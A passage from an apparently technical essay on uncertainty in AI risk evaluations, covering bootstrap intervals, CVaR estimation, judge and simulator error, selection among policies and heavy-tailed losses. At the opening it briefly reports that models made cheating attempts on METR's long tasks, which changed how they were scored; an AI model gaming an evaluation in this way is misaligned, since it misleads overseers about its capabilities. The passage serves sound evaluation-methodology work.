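| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
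| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, comes from extrapolating the curve, since the suite has no tasks anywhere near that long.

Changing the scoring rule also moves the estimate more than sampling error does. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, because that interval was calculated using the standard rule. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

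Two other problems were the same in every resample. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting method made the curves too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap also treats the human completion times as exact, although METR estimates that only 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A tentative correction for this noise lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7.6.

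METR thinks the largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which the bootstrap covers. Most of the alternative analyses METR tried gave estimates within the published intervals.

METR bootstraps each model separately, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally capable. The models attempted the same tasks, so a paired bootstrap would probably give a much clearer comparison.

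### Errors by the judge

Judge errors that cancel out on average do little harm to a mean score. They add to the variation between runs, so resampling the runs accounts for them. A bias that affects all runs shifts every resample by the same amount, so it moves the interval without widening it.

When violations are rare, even occasional judge errors can bias the risk estimate, because most rollouts are harmless and some will be flagged by mistake. Suppose a judge recognizes every violation by Duffey's policy B but also flags 2% of harmless rollouts. B's true violation probability is 2%, so the judge flags 2% + 0.98 × 2%, or 3.96%, of rollouts on average. Running more rollouts narrows the interval around 3.96% without correcting the bias.

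An evaluator who knows the false alarm rate f can correct the reported rate q. If the judge misses no violations, the true probability is

p = (q − f) / (1 − f)

But f has to be estimated from rollouts that people have checked. If the judge wrongly flags 4 of 200 harmless rollouts, the Wilson interval for f is 0.8% to 5.0%. Even if unlimited rollouts showed that q is exactly 3.96%, p could be anywhere from zero to 3.2%. To include this uncertainty in a bootstrap interval, the evaluator also resamples the checked rollouts and recomputes the correction for each resample.

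In the constraint-violation benchmark, Li and colleagues bootstrap the final median ratings and so treat them as exact. They separately report that each pair of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation in 86.5% to 95.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's violation rate was 38.8% by its own ratings and 43.8% by the median of the other three judges' ratings. The benchmark excludes self-ratings. The agreement is reassuring, but the judges could share a bias, and no people checked the ratings.

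### Errors in the simulator

Duffey's environment shows how much a single wrong setting can matter. If the real switching rate were 3% per step instead of 2%, the true values would be quite different:

| | A, 2% rate | A, 3% rate | B, 2% rate | B, 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 8.80 | 2.64 | 8.86 | 4.25 |
| Violation probability | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| CVaR (α = 0.05) | 47.4 | 48.7 | 37.6 | 38.8 |

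The increase in A's violation probability is more than 30 times the distance from the middle of Duffey's bootstrap interval to either end.

A's mean utility falls by 70%, but its CVaR rises by only 3%, because the worst 5% of outcomes were already very early switches with losses close to the maximum of 50. For CVaR, this is the opposite of the effect Duffey describes, in which a modest increase in adverse conditions can disproportionately affect tail risk while leaving expected utility largely unchanged.

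Researchers who study simulation call this problem input uncertainty. A simulator's settings usually come from limited data, and the error in the settings carries over to the results. If the data are available, the evaluator can bootstrap them too. Suppose the 2% rate came from records of 1,000 steps in the normal state, 20 of which ended in a switch. The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 steps from the records with replacement and calculate the switching rate.
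2. Run the simulator at that rate and compute the risk estimate.
3. Repeat both steps many times and take the percentiles of the estimates.

The Wilson formula applied to these records gives an interval of 1.3% to 3.1% for the switching rate. A's violation probability could therefore lie between 5.1% and 11.7%, a range about 30 times as wide as Duffey's interval. This range would narrow with more records but not with more rollouts.

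Each repetition also needs enough rollouts, because simulation noise adds to the spread. With 100 rollouts per repetition, the standard deviation of A's estimates would be about 1.9 times what uncertainty in the switching rate alone would produce. With 1,000, it would be about 1.12 times. Lam's cheap bootstrap suits this problem because it needs only five or ten repetitions, which leaves more computing time for each one.

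Resampling the records can't correct a simulator with the wrong structure. In Duffey's environment the adverse state lasts until the end of the rollout, but a real system might recover. An aggressive policy might also make the switch to that state more likely. The evaluator can examine these possibilities only by building them into the simulator and running it again.

Duffey asks evaluators to report the simulator's assumptions, how they calibrated it, and how the results change with its main settings. If the calibration is weak, Duffey would interpret the results as "bounds under stated assumptions". That interpretation is too generous, because if the real switching rate is 3%, A's estimated violation probability of 7.8% is too low and so is not an upper bound on the real probability.

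Vincent and colleagues derive bounds that hold as long as the true distribution of outcomes is within a distance of the simulated one that the evaluator specifies. This distance is hard to choose because the evaluator cannot estimate it from the rollouts.

Simulated people can introduce errors that are harder to notice. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, studied language models that play the customer in tests of AI assistants. They gave a simulated customer 500 sets of instructions, such as which trains to try before asking for a taxi. It followed them correctly in 62.8% of conversations when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of each attempt. The sampling error in each figure is at most about four percentage points. Counting every failed conversation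 against the assistant would therefore heavily penalize the first reporting style for the simulated customer's mistakes.

The wording of a question can change the result. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' medical questions in neutral language while keeping the clinical content. A larger share of the language models' suggested diagnoses was then plausible, but the models missed more of the most likely and most dangerous conditions. If a scenario generator always uses one style of wording, resampling its scenarios cannot show this effect.

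The most direct check is to compare simulated results with real ones. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents shop in two versions of the same online store and compared the results with those of real customers. In 77% of comparisons, the simulation correctly predicted which version would lead customers to add more products to their carts, while random guessing would be right about half the time.

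## Intervals for CVaR when the loss has finite variance

The standard error formula for CVaR is almost as simple as the one for a mean, and with many rollouts it gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap. With few rollouts, both intervals tend to understate the risk because the estimate depends on a handful of extreme losses.

### Estimating CVaR from rollouts

The CVaR estimate is the average of the largest αN losses from N rollouts, where α = 0.05. If αN is not a whole number, the last loss gets fractional weight. With 250 rollouts, αN is 12.5, so the estimate uses the 12 largest losses at full weight and the 13th at half weight.

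Rounding the tail to a whole number of losses can noticeably change the CVaR estimate. *Interval Estimation of Actuarial Risk Measures* (Kaiser and Brazauskas, 2006) analyzes the damage from 142 large fires in Norway. The worst 5% is 7.1 fires, and the paper averages the eight largest losses to get 15.8 million kroner. Counting the seven largest losses in full and a tenth of the eighth would give 16.9 million, about 7% more.

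The definition from the first section can be rearranged into a form that is easier to use. With v for VaR,

CVaR = v + E[(L − v)₊] / α

where (L − v)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds v, or zero if it does not. For a sample, the evaluator uses the estimated VaR and replaces the expectation with an average over the rollouts. Losses exactly equal to v add nothing to the excess, so tied losses cause no trouble.

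They do make the formula printed in Duffey's preprint inaccurate, because it averages every loss at or above VaR. For policy A, it would have given about 46.84 instead of 47.41. Bootstrapping would not have revealed the mistake, because with 200,000 rollouts the interval would have been about 46.80 to 46.89, which is narrow and entirely below the true CVaR.

The error can be far larger than this. Suppose a policy loses 100 in 2% of rollouts and nothing in the rest. Its VaR is zero because fewer than 5% of rollouts lose anything. Every rollout is therefore "at or above VaR", so the printed formula returns the overall mean of 2. The true CVaR is 0.02 × 100 / 0.05 = 40.

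### The standard error

If the evaluator knew the true VaR, the CVaR estimate would be a constant plus an ordinary average of the excesses, divided by α. Its standard error would be

sd((L − v)₊) / (α√N)

In practice the evaluator also has to estimate v, but a small error in v hardly changes the CVaR estimate. Raising v by a small amount d raises the first term of the CVaR formula by d. It also lowers the excess of every loss above v by d, which lowers the second term by d × P(L > v) / α. For continuous losses P(L > v) equals α, so the two changes cancel. The losses in Duffey's environment aren't continuous, but so many rollouts share the loss of 43.6 that a large sample of A almost always gives the exact VaR.

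Like the formula for a mean, this one needs a finite variance, here for the excess losses.

For policy A, the excess over 43.6 is 6.4 with probability 0.02, 3.2 with probability 0.0196, and zero otherwise. Its mean is 0.1907 and its mean square is 1.0199, so its standard deviation is √(1.0199 − 0.1907²) = 0.992. With 200,000 rollouts, the standard error is 0.992 / (0.05 × √200,000) = 0.0444, and the 95% interval is the estimate ± 0.087.

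Kaiser and Brazauskas use an equivalent version,

√( [ s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − v)² ] / αN )

where s² is the variance among the worst 5% of losses. This version shows why one tempting shortcut fails. An evaluator might treat the worst 10,000 of A's losses as an ordinary sample of 10,000 and compute the standard error of their mean, which uses only s². But those losses are not a random sample from a fixed group. Another 200,000 rollouts would contain a different number of very early switches, and the boundary of the worst 5% could move too. The second term in the bracket accounts for this, and for A it makes up 70% of the total. The shortcut gives ± 0.047 instead of ± 0.087, and its interval would contain the true CVaR only about 71% of the time.

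### Duffey's published intervals

The formula and Duffey's bootstrap agree closely:

| | True CVaR | Estimate | Duffey's bootstrap interval | Interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 47.41 | 47.443 | 47.358 to 47.531 | 47.356 to 47.530 |
| Policy B | 37.58 | 37.604 | 37.519 to 37.690 | 37.523 to 37.685 |

All four intervals contain the true value. The published interval for B is about 5% wider than the formula's, but random error from using a finite number of resamples easily explains this. With 10,000 rollouts in the worst 5%, an evaluator can use either method.

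The agreement does not hold for small evaluations. With 200 rollouts, only ten losses enter the estimate, and the formula gives ± 2.75. A typical sample of A has four rollouts at each of the three largest losses, which are 50, 46.8 and 43.6. The estimate is then 47.44, and the formula's interval runs from 44.7 to 50.2. A cannot lose more than 50, so the top of this interval is impossible.

An evaluator who knows the largest possible loss can cut the interval off there, but an endpoint above that loss is still a sign that the estimate's distribution is not close to normal at this sample size.

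The percentile interval cannot have this defect, because no resample contains a loss larger than the largest one observed. In the same sample its upper end is 49.4. But the percentile interval misses the true CVaR whenever the largest observed loss is smaller than the true CVaR. With 100 rollouts of A, there is a 13% chance that no rollout switches before its first step. The largest loss is then at most 46.8, so the whole interval lies below the true CVaR of 47.41. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed 87%.

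The formula often does better in these unlucky samples. If 100 rollouts contain no losses of 50 but two losses each of 46.8, 43.6 and 40.4, the estimate is 44.2 and the formula's interval is 40.3 to 48.1. This interval includes the true value, which is larger than any loss in the sample.

### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The batching example showed that the CVaR estimate has a downward bias in small samples. Another way of writing CVaR explains why:

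CVaR = the smallest value of c + E[(L − c)₊] / α over all numbers c

The minimum occurs when c is the VaR. In a sample, the evaluator in effect picks the c that gives the smallest result for those rollouts. Using the true VaR would give the true CVaR on average. The chosen c gives the same result or a smaller one, so the average estimate cannot be above the true CVaR and is usually below it.

For continuous losses and large N, the bias is approximately

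−(1 − α) / (2N × f(v))

where f(v) is the density of losses at VaR, a measure of how closely losses are packed there. If they are sparse, the estimated VaR is imprecise and the bias is larger. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so bias matters mainly in small evaluations. For A with 200 rollouts, the estimate is about 0.35 too low on average, compared with a standard error of 1.4.

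Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, tested whether the bootstrap can remove this bias. They studied insurance, where simulating one scenario could take several minutes and simulating 1,000 could take more than 20 hours, so running more scenarios was often impractical.

The correction treats the observed losses as the population. The average of the resampled estimates, T̄*, is lower than the original estimate T for the same reason that T tends to be lower than the true CVaR. The difference T − T̄* therefore estimates the missing amount, and adding it to T gives the corrected estimate

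2T − T̄*

Kim and Hardy prove that this correction always raises the CVaR estimate. They also use an exact formula for T̄* that gives each ranked loss a fixed weight, which avoids the random error of resampling.

They simulated 20,000 samples from each of three loss models. Two were for the cost of a ten-year investment guarantee, and the third was a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail but still a finite variance. The results for samples of 200 losses, as percentages of the true CVaR, were:

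| Loss model | Bias before correction | Bias after correction | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, lognormal share prices | −2.68% | 0.00% | 17.10% | 17.27% |
| Guarantee, prices that switch between calm and volatile periods | −2.08% | 0.01% | 12.85% | 12.95% |
| Pareto | −1.32% | 0.06% | 18.03% | 18.31% |

Total error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation. The correction removed almost all the bias but made the estimate slightly more variable, so the total error rose a little. With 1,000 losses, the original bias was at most about half a percent.

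An evaluator who cares about the direction of errors may still want the correction, since it removes the bias toward making policies look safe and increases random variation only slightly. Kim and Hardy cite a rule of thumb that a correction is worthwhile if the estimated bias is more than a quarter of the standard error. A is almost exactly at that threshold with 200 rollouts. They advise against the same correction for VaR, where it sometimes increased the bias.

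Reporting T̄* itself as the estimate makes the bias worse. In the lognormal example it doubled the bias, to −5.37%.

Ahn and Shyamalkumar (2010), in *An asymptotic analysis of the bootstrap bias correction for the empirical cte*, explain the extra variation. ("CTE", or conditional tail expectation, is the actuarial name for CVaR.) The bias depends on the density of losses at VaR, and a standard way to estimate that density is to count the observations in a window around VaR. The bootstrap correction behaves roughly like such a count with too narrow a window. A narrow window excludes losses far from VaR, so little bias remains, but it contains few observations, so the count is noisy.

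According to Ahn and Shyamalkumar, the relative error of the bootstrap's bias estimate shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rollouts. For smooth loss distributions, methods that choose the window directly can come close to N^(−1/2), so halving the error takes about four times as many. The bootstrap is the best possible method only for densities much rougher than those usual in practice. This weakness is in estimating the bias, which is a small part of the total error, so few evaluators of simulated policies will need the more elaborate methods.

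Dependence between observations can make the downward bias worse. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) studies the estimates that banks use to decide how much capital to set aside. A bank often has one year of daily data but needs to know its possible losses over ten days, so it uses overlapping ten-day periods, each sharing nine days with the next. The overlap biased all six of the CVaR estimators compared in the paper downward. Giving more weight to the largest losses reduced the bias but did not remove it.

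An AI evaluator who cut one long simulation into overlapping rollouts would have the same problem. Resampling whole blocks of the simulation could widen the interval to reflect the dependence, but would not by itself correct the low estimate. Running each rollout separately avoids both the dependence and the low estimate.

### Coverage with few tail observations

Kaiser and Brazauskas measured the coverage of both kinds of interval. They generated losses from Pareto, lognormal and exponential distributions that all had a CVaR of 2.107. The Pareto distribution had a tail index of 5.5, so its variance was finite. They used samples of 25, 50, 100 and 250 losses, drew 5,000 samples in each of five repetitions, and took 1,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval.

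For CVaR they published the results for 100 losses, where only five observations are in the worst 5%. The intervals were meant to have 95% coverage:

| Losses drawn from | Formula | Percentile bootstrap | Interval from a fitted distribution of the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 81% | 79% | 95% |
| Lognormal | 79% | 78% | 95% |
| Exponential | 85% | 82% | 94% |

The formula did slightly better than the bootstrap in all three cases, but neither is acceptable because both miss the true value three to four times as often as they should.

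The formula's interval also falls below the true CVaR much more often than above it. For exponential losses, an approximate calculation suggests that the interval lies entirely below the true CVaR in about 14% of samples and entirely above it in fewer than 1%. As with the mean of skewed losses, this happens because a sample without the largest losses underestimates CVaR and also has too small a standard error.

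Accurate intervals are much easier to get for VaR than for CVaR. In the same simulations, with 100 losses, an interval between two ranked losses had 95% coverage for VaR, while the percentile bootstrap had 88%.

The good results for fitted distributions in the last column of the table depend on choosing the right type of distribution. If an evaluator knows that losses are lognormal, all 100 of them help to estimate the curve, which then determines the average of the worst 5%. When Kaiser and Brazauskas fitted an exponential distribution to the Pareto losses by maximum likelihood, coverage fell to 35%. Fitting a Pareto distribution to exponential losses gave 41% coverage. They had deliberately chosen three distributions with such similar shapes that simple checks would probably not distinguish them.

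Kaiser and Brazauskas also replaced about 5% of the losses with much larger values, between 10 and 50. They still measured coverage against the original CVaR of 2.107, although the worst 5% of the altered losses average about 30. Coverage fell to 42% for the formula and to 18% or 19% for the bootstrap, and they recommend fitting a distribution by methods that limit the influence of extreme observations. This may be good advice for records that contain mistakes, but it would be dangerous for simulated rollouts. If the extreme losses come from real failures in the simulator, they are the risk that the evaluator wants to measure, and a method that limits their influence would understate it.

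### How many rollouts are enough

The CVaR estimate behaves like an average of excess losses, so the earlier approximation for means gives a rough idea of how fast coverage improves. The excesses are highly skewed because 95% of them are zero. For exponential losses, the skewness of the excesses is 9.4, compared with 2 for the losses.

The formula's interval for the CVaR of an exponential loss should therefore fall below the true value about 5% of the time with 1,000 rollouts and about 3.3% with 10,000, instead of 2.5%. Meeting Hesterberg's standard, an error of at most 0.25 percentage points on each side, would take roughly 100,000 rollouts, about 20 times as many as for the mean of the same losses. For Policy A, whose losses have an upper limit, the same calculation gives about 34,000.

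These figures leave out the bias and some smaller effects, so they are somewhat optimistic. They suggest that an evaluator should have at least several hundred rollouts in the worst 5%, and several thousand if an approval decision is close.

The BCa method improves on the percentile interval by adjusting the percentiles for bias and skewness, but its upper end still cannot exceed the largest loss in the sample. In the 200-rollout sample of A, it moves the upper end from 49.4 to either 49.7 or 50. The limit is harmless for A because the sample contains the largest loss the policy can have. But if a policy has rare, much larger losses that the sample missed, BCa cannot account for them.

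Some actuaries combine BCa with a fitted distribution. They fit, for example, a lognormal curve to each resample, calculate CVaR from the curve, and take BCa percentiles of the results. The interval's upper end can then exceed the largest observed loss. BCa does not assume that the estimate is normally distributed, but the interval still depends on choosing the right curve. The wrong curve can give very low coverage, such as the 35% reported above.

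### Upper bounds for approval decisions

To decide whether CVaR is below its limit κ, an institution needs only a one-sided upper bound, as it does for a violation probability. The 95% bound from the formula is

estimate + 1.645 standard errors

and from the bootstrap it is the 95th percentile of the resampled estimates. The upper end of an ordinary 95% interval is a stricter bound, at the 97.5% level.

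MAP-AI also allows an institution to compare the estimate alone with κ. If a policy's true CVaR is just above κ, the estimate falls below κ in about half of evaluations, and the downward bias in small samples can make this more likely. A valid upper bound falls below κ in at most 5% of evaluations.

Suppose κ is 47. Policy A, at 47.41, should then fail, but with 1,000 rollouts its estimate is below 47 more than a quarter of the time. If the institution uses the upper bound instead of the estimate, A passes only a few percent of the time.

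Using the upper bound also means rejecting some acceptable policies, but the evaluator can limit this by choosing the number of rollouts in advance. If κ is 48, policy A is acceptable with a margin of 0.59. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin has to be about 2.5 standard errors, with 1.645 for the bound and 0.84 to allow for an unlucky estimate. This takes about 7,100 rollouts. Doubling the margin cuts the required number to a quarter.

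The institution can use an ordinary 95% bound for each of MAP-AI's two limits without making either bound stricter. A policy that exceeds either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing both. A policy that meets both limits is more likely to be rejected than it would be under a single test, because it can fail either one.

All this assumes that the bound has its stated coverage. With only five losses in the tail, as in Kaiser and Brazauskas's simulations, the actual coverage is much lower than stated.

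### The READY rule

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) contains a more complete rule for CVaR. It describes Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a framework from Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. READY evaluates an AI agent together with an oversight rule, which determines when a person reviews the agent's work. The main test is whether the two together succeed often enough. A company can add a limit on CVaR where some failures are much worse than others.

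The CVaR test works as follows:

1. Choose the oversight rule using one set of cases, then freeze it.
2. Fix the loss function, the tail share, the CVaR limit and the confidence level before looking at any results from a second, held-out set.
3. Calculate the losses on the held-out cases and estimate CVaR with the minimum formula, which handles ties correctly.
4. Resample the held-out cases, keeping repeated runs of a case together, and take an upper percentile of the resampled estimates as the upper bound.
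5. Approve the system on this criterion only if the bound is at or below the limit.
6. Report how many observations contributed to the tail estimate.

If there are too few cases for a precise enough bound, the result is "insufficient evidence". The company may not relax the limit to get an answer.

This improves considerably on comparing a point estimate with κ. The tail count is especially useful because it shows whether the bound is based on five losses or five thousand. READY's case study, which tests agents on audits of medical records, held out 375 of its 750 cases. In a held-out set of that size, a tail share of 0.05 would leave about 19 observations in the tail. A share of 0.01, which Chatrath and colleagues use as an example of weak evidence, would leave fewer than four.

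The weak point is step 4. It uses an upper percentile of resampled CVaR estimates, the kind of bound that performed poorly in Kaiser and Brazauskas's simulations, and READY sets no minimum number of tail observations. Checking whether the bound is "precise" does not solve this, because if the held-out cases happen to include no disasters, the resampled estimates will be close together and the bound will look very precise. A better safeguard would be a fixed minimum tail count, chosen by testing coverage on losses with a similar shape.

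READY also warns against treating guesses as data. If a loss depends on how well a human reviewer would have handled a case that nobody reviewed, the evaluator must either include uncertainty about the reviewer's performance in the resampling or report the CVaR as conditional on an assumption about that performance.

### Choosing among several policies

A 95% upper bound holds for a policy the evaluator chose before seeing the results, but not for the best of several policies if the same rollouts were used to choose the policy and to compute the bound.

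Suppose a developer tests ten policies on separate sets of rollouts, and all ten have a true CVaR just above the limit. Each policy has a 5% chance of getting a bound below the limit by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If the developer presents only the policy with the lowest bound, that nominal 95% bound is correct 60% of the time.

The winner's estimate is also too low. If ten policies have the same true value and equally precise estimates, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.5 standard errors below that value. For policies like A with 1,000 rollouts each, that is almost one point of loss. The bootstrap does not account for this bias because it resamples the winner's rollouts as if the policy had not been chosen for its low estimate.

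Running all the policies in the same scenarios reduces the problem somewhat. Their estimates then tend to be too high or too low together, so chance has less influence on which policy looks best. The problem remains unless the policies respond to the scenarios in the same way.

MAP-AI is exposed to this kind of selection when it chooses among the admitted policies by expected utility. If some inadmissible policies passed by luck, this step may favor them, because riskier policies often earn more in normal conditions.

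The simplest remedy is to choose a policy on one set of rollouts and calculate the bound from a new set. READY requires this separation. In its case study, Chatrath and colleagues chose 496 oversight rules under their main assumption about human reviewers, one for each combination of 16 agents and 31 reliability targets. They required each rule to exceed its target by five percentage points on the first set of cases, but 27 rules still failed to qualify on the held-out cases. Some of these failures reflect the strictness of the confidence bound. The case study tested success rates, but CVaR requires the same separation. This is usually easy with a simulator, because the evaluator can generate as many new rollouts as the budget allows.

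If new rollouts are impractical, the evaluator can make every bound stricter, as Vincent and colleagues do. With ten policies, allowing each bound a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5% keeps the chance of any error at or below 5% and raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.645 to 2.58. This works less well with a percentile bootstrap, which would then need the 99.5th percentile of the resampled estimates. In a small sample, that percentile is often close to the largest observed loss and provides little information about larger losses.

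A developer whose policy fails can change it slightly and try again. READY correctly requires new held-out cases after every change, but each new version still has up to a 5% chance of passing when it should not. After 14 independent attempts with policies just above the limit, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%. An institution therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested, including the ones that failed, and should set the confidence level for the whole series of attempts.

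## Why resampling fails for heavy-tailed losses

Bootstrap intervals for a mean or a CVaR work only if no single rollout has much influence on the estimate once there are enough rollouts. Some heavy-tailed loss distributions never meet this condition. However many rollouts the evaluator adds, the largest loss's contribution to the estimate stays about as large as the total sampling error, so the interval depends mainly on how large that loss happened to be.

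### Three ranges of the tail index

Here, a loss is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large loss falls only as a power of its size: P(L ≥ x) ≈ x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Doubling the size of a loss makes it eight times as rare if a is 3, but only about 2.8 times as rare if a is 1.5. Under a normal or exponential distribution, the probability of a large loss falls faster than x^(−a) for any a.

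If the index is above 2, the variance is finite, and both the formula and the bootstrap work once the sample is large enough, though that can mean a very large sample. At an index of 3 or below, the skewness is infinite, so the earlier estimates of how many rollouts are enough do not apply. Bootstrap intervals can be unreliable even at an index of 4. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) used such inputs to estimate the probability of a very rare event, and the intervals missed the true probability far too often with fewer than 10 million samples.

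If the index is between 1 and 2, the mean and CVaR exist but the variance is infinite. Indices in this range occur in real data. In *Estimation of and Inference about the Expected Shortfall for Time Series*, Linton and Xiao (2012) put the index of daily changes in the Russian ruble from 1993 to 2011 at about 1.3.

If the tail index is 1 or below, the mean and CVaR are infinite, but the software will still print a finite estimate. At an index of exactly 1, a typical CVaR estimate might be about 120 with 1,000 rollouts, and it would keep rising by about 46 with every tenfold increase in rollouts.

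### How one loss takes over the bootstrap

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto, for which P(L > x) is exactly x^(−a) when x is at least 1. On average, one of N rollouts exceeds N^(1/a), so the largest loss in a sample is usually around that size.

With an index of 3, the largest of 1,000 losses is around 10, and their sum has a standard deviation of 27. With a million rollouts, the largest loss is around 100 and the standard deviation of the sum is 870. The ratio of the largest loss to the standard deviation therefore falls from more than a third to about a ninth.

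With a tail index a of 1.5, the largest of 1,000 losses is around 100. The sum of N losses has no finite standard deviation, but its typical error grows in proportion to N^(1/a), as the largest loss does. Increasing the number of rollouts from 1,000 to a million makes both 100 times as large, so the largest loss stays the same size relative to the error.

The largest loss is missing from about 37% of bootstrap resamples, appears once in 37%, and appears twice or more in 26%. Each missing or extra copy changes the resampled sum by the full size of that loss, which is comparable to the entire sampling error. The width and shape of the bootstrap distribution therefore depend heavily on a single observation.

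The largest loss varies widely from one evaluation to the next. With 1,000 rollouts and a tail index of 1.5, it is below 57 in a tenth of evaluations and above 448 in another tenth. A million rollouts would multiply both figures by 100 and leave their ratio at about eight. Two evaluators who test the same policy can therefore get bootstrap distributions of very different widths, and running more rollouts does not shrink the relative difference.

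A resample also gets the pattern of extreme losses wrong. *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions* (Cornea and Davidson, 2012) identifies this as the reason resampling fails. A fresh evaluation would produce a new largest loss and a distinct second-largest loss some way below it, but a resample often has two or three identical losses at the top.

### What the theorems say

Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, considered independent draws with infinite variance whose average, suitably scaled, converges to a stable law, one of the family of distributions that replace the normal curve in this setting. He proved that the bootstrap distribution of the average has a random limit that depends on the sample, whereas the true sampling distribution has a fixed limit. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance*,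 reached the same conclusion by a different proof, which starts from a large-sample approximation to the bootstrap distribution.

These results left open whether a condition weaker than finite variance might be enough. Giné and Zinn answered most of that question in *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989). The bootstrap of the mean works almost surely, meaning for practically every infinite sequence of draws, only if the variance is finite. Even to work in probability, meaning that failures become ever rarer as N grows, it requires the scaled average to converge to a normal distribution.

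A few borderline distributions meet the weaker condition. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom has a tail index of exactly 2 and infinite variance, but its average still converges to a normal distribution, a little more slowly than usual. When the tail index is below 2, the average does not converge to a normal distribution.

Hall (1990) showed in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that the bootstrap distribution of a mean converges if and only if the draws meet the condition for a normal limit or their tails fall more slowly than any power. The second case has a Poisson limit but is useless here, because the mean is infinite. For tails between these two cases, a few extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution.

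None of the four results gives a coverage rate. For some distributions, bootstrap intervals contain the true value nearly 95% of the time even though the bootstrap distribution does not converge.

### From the mean to CVaR

CVaR equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR, divided by α. Subtracting VaR from large losses does not change how fast their tail decays, so the excesses have the same tail index as the losses. If the losses have infinite variance, so do the excesses, and the argument for the mean applies to them too.

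Resampling still works for VaR when losses are heavy-tailed, because VaR depends on how many losses exceed a threshold and not on how far they exceed it. The VaR estimate is therefore approximately normal whatever the tail index, as long as the losses have a positive density around VaR. Banerjee and Chakrabarty proved a related result in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) for a bootstrap whose resamples are smaller than the original sample. This bootstrap works for quantiles if the data have any finite moment, even a fractional one.

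Linton and Xiao derived the limiting distribution of the error in estimated CVaR when the tail index a is between 1 and 2. It is a stable distribution, and estimating VaR first doesn't change it, because the error in VaR shrinks faster. With N rollouts, the error in CVaR shrinks in proportion to N^(−(1−1/a)), compared with N^(−1/2) when the variance is finite. Halving the error takes eight times as many rollouts when a is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when a is 1.1.

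They also simulated how slowly the estimate improves with more data. In one series, each value was half the previous one plus a random shock with a tail index of 1.5. The average absolute error of the estimated 5% CVaR fell from 7.2 with 100 observations to 3.8 with 1,000. At the usual square-root rate, it would have fallen to 2.3.

Replacing the bootstrap with the standard error formula does not help. The formula needs the variance of the excesses, which is infinite, and the variance computed from the sample depends on the largest loss, just as the bootstrap does. The multiplier of 1.96 is also wrong because it comes from the normal distribution. *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis, 2010) makes the same point about the normal approximation for CVaR and describes infinite variance as frequent in practice.

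The stable distribution is also skewed. For independent losses with one heavy tail of index a, the estimate falls below the true CVaR in a fraction 1/a of large evaluations, or two out of three when a = 1.5. The other third contain an unusually large loss and overestimate CVaR, sometimes greatly.

### A Pareto example

Suppose 1,000 rollouts produce Pareto losses with index a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and the tail share is 0.05. VaR is then 0.05^(−1/1.5) = 7.37. The average Pareto loss above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold. That factor is 3 here, so the true CVaR is 22.1.

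A loss exceeds 100 with probability 0.001, and losses above 100 average 300. They make up a fiftieth of the worst 5% of losses, so they contribute 300/50 = 6.0 to CVaR, or 27% of it. An evaluation of 1,000 rollouts contains one such loss on average, but 37% of evaluations this size contain none. In those cases, no resample can include the losses that account for 27% of CVaR.

The same calculation works for any index and sample size. Losses above a threshold m contribute an amount proportional to m × m^(−a), which is their average size times their probability. Dividing the contribution above m by the contribution above VaR gives (m/VaR)^(−(a−1)). With m at the typical maximum N^(1/a) and VaR at α^(−1/a), the ratio m/VaR is (αN)^(1/a). The share of CVaR above the typical maximum is therefore

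(αN)^(−(1−1/a))

| Tail index | 1,000 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts | 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 57% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 13% | 6% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

To reduce the share to 1%, an evaluator needs 20,000 rollouts at an index of 3 and 20 million at an index of 1.5.

Most evaluations give an estimate that is too low, but the errors nearly cancel when averaged over many evaluations, because some contain a loss far above 100 and offset the others. About 3% contain a loss above 1,000, which by itself adds at least 20 to the estimate. An institution that runs only one evaluation, however, most likely gets an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

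### How far coverage falls

The mildest published figures come from Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*. They bootstrapped the mean of 20 to 500 draws from symmetric stable distributions, with 50,000 simulated samples for each setting. The intervals were meant to have 95% coverage:

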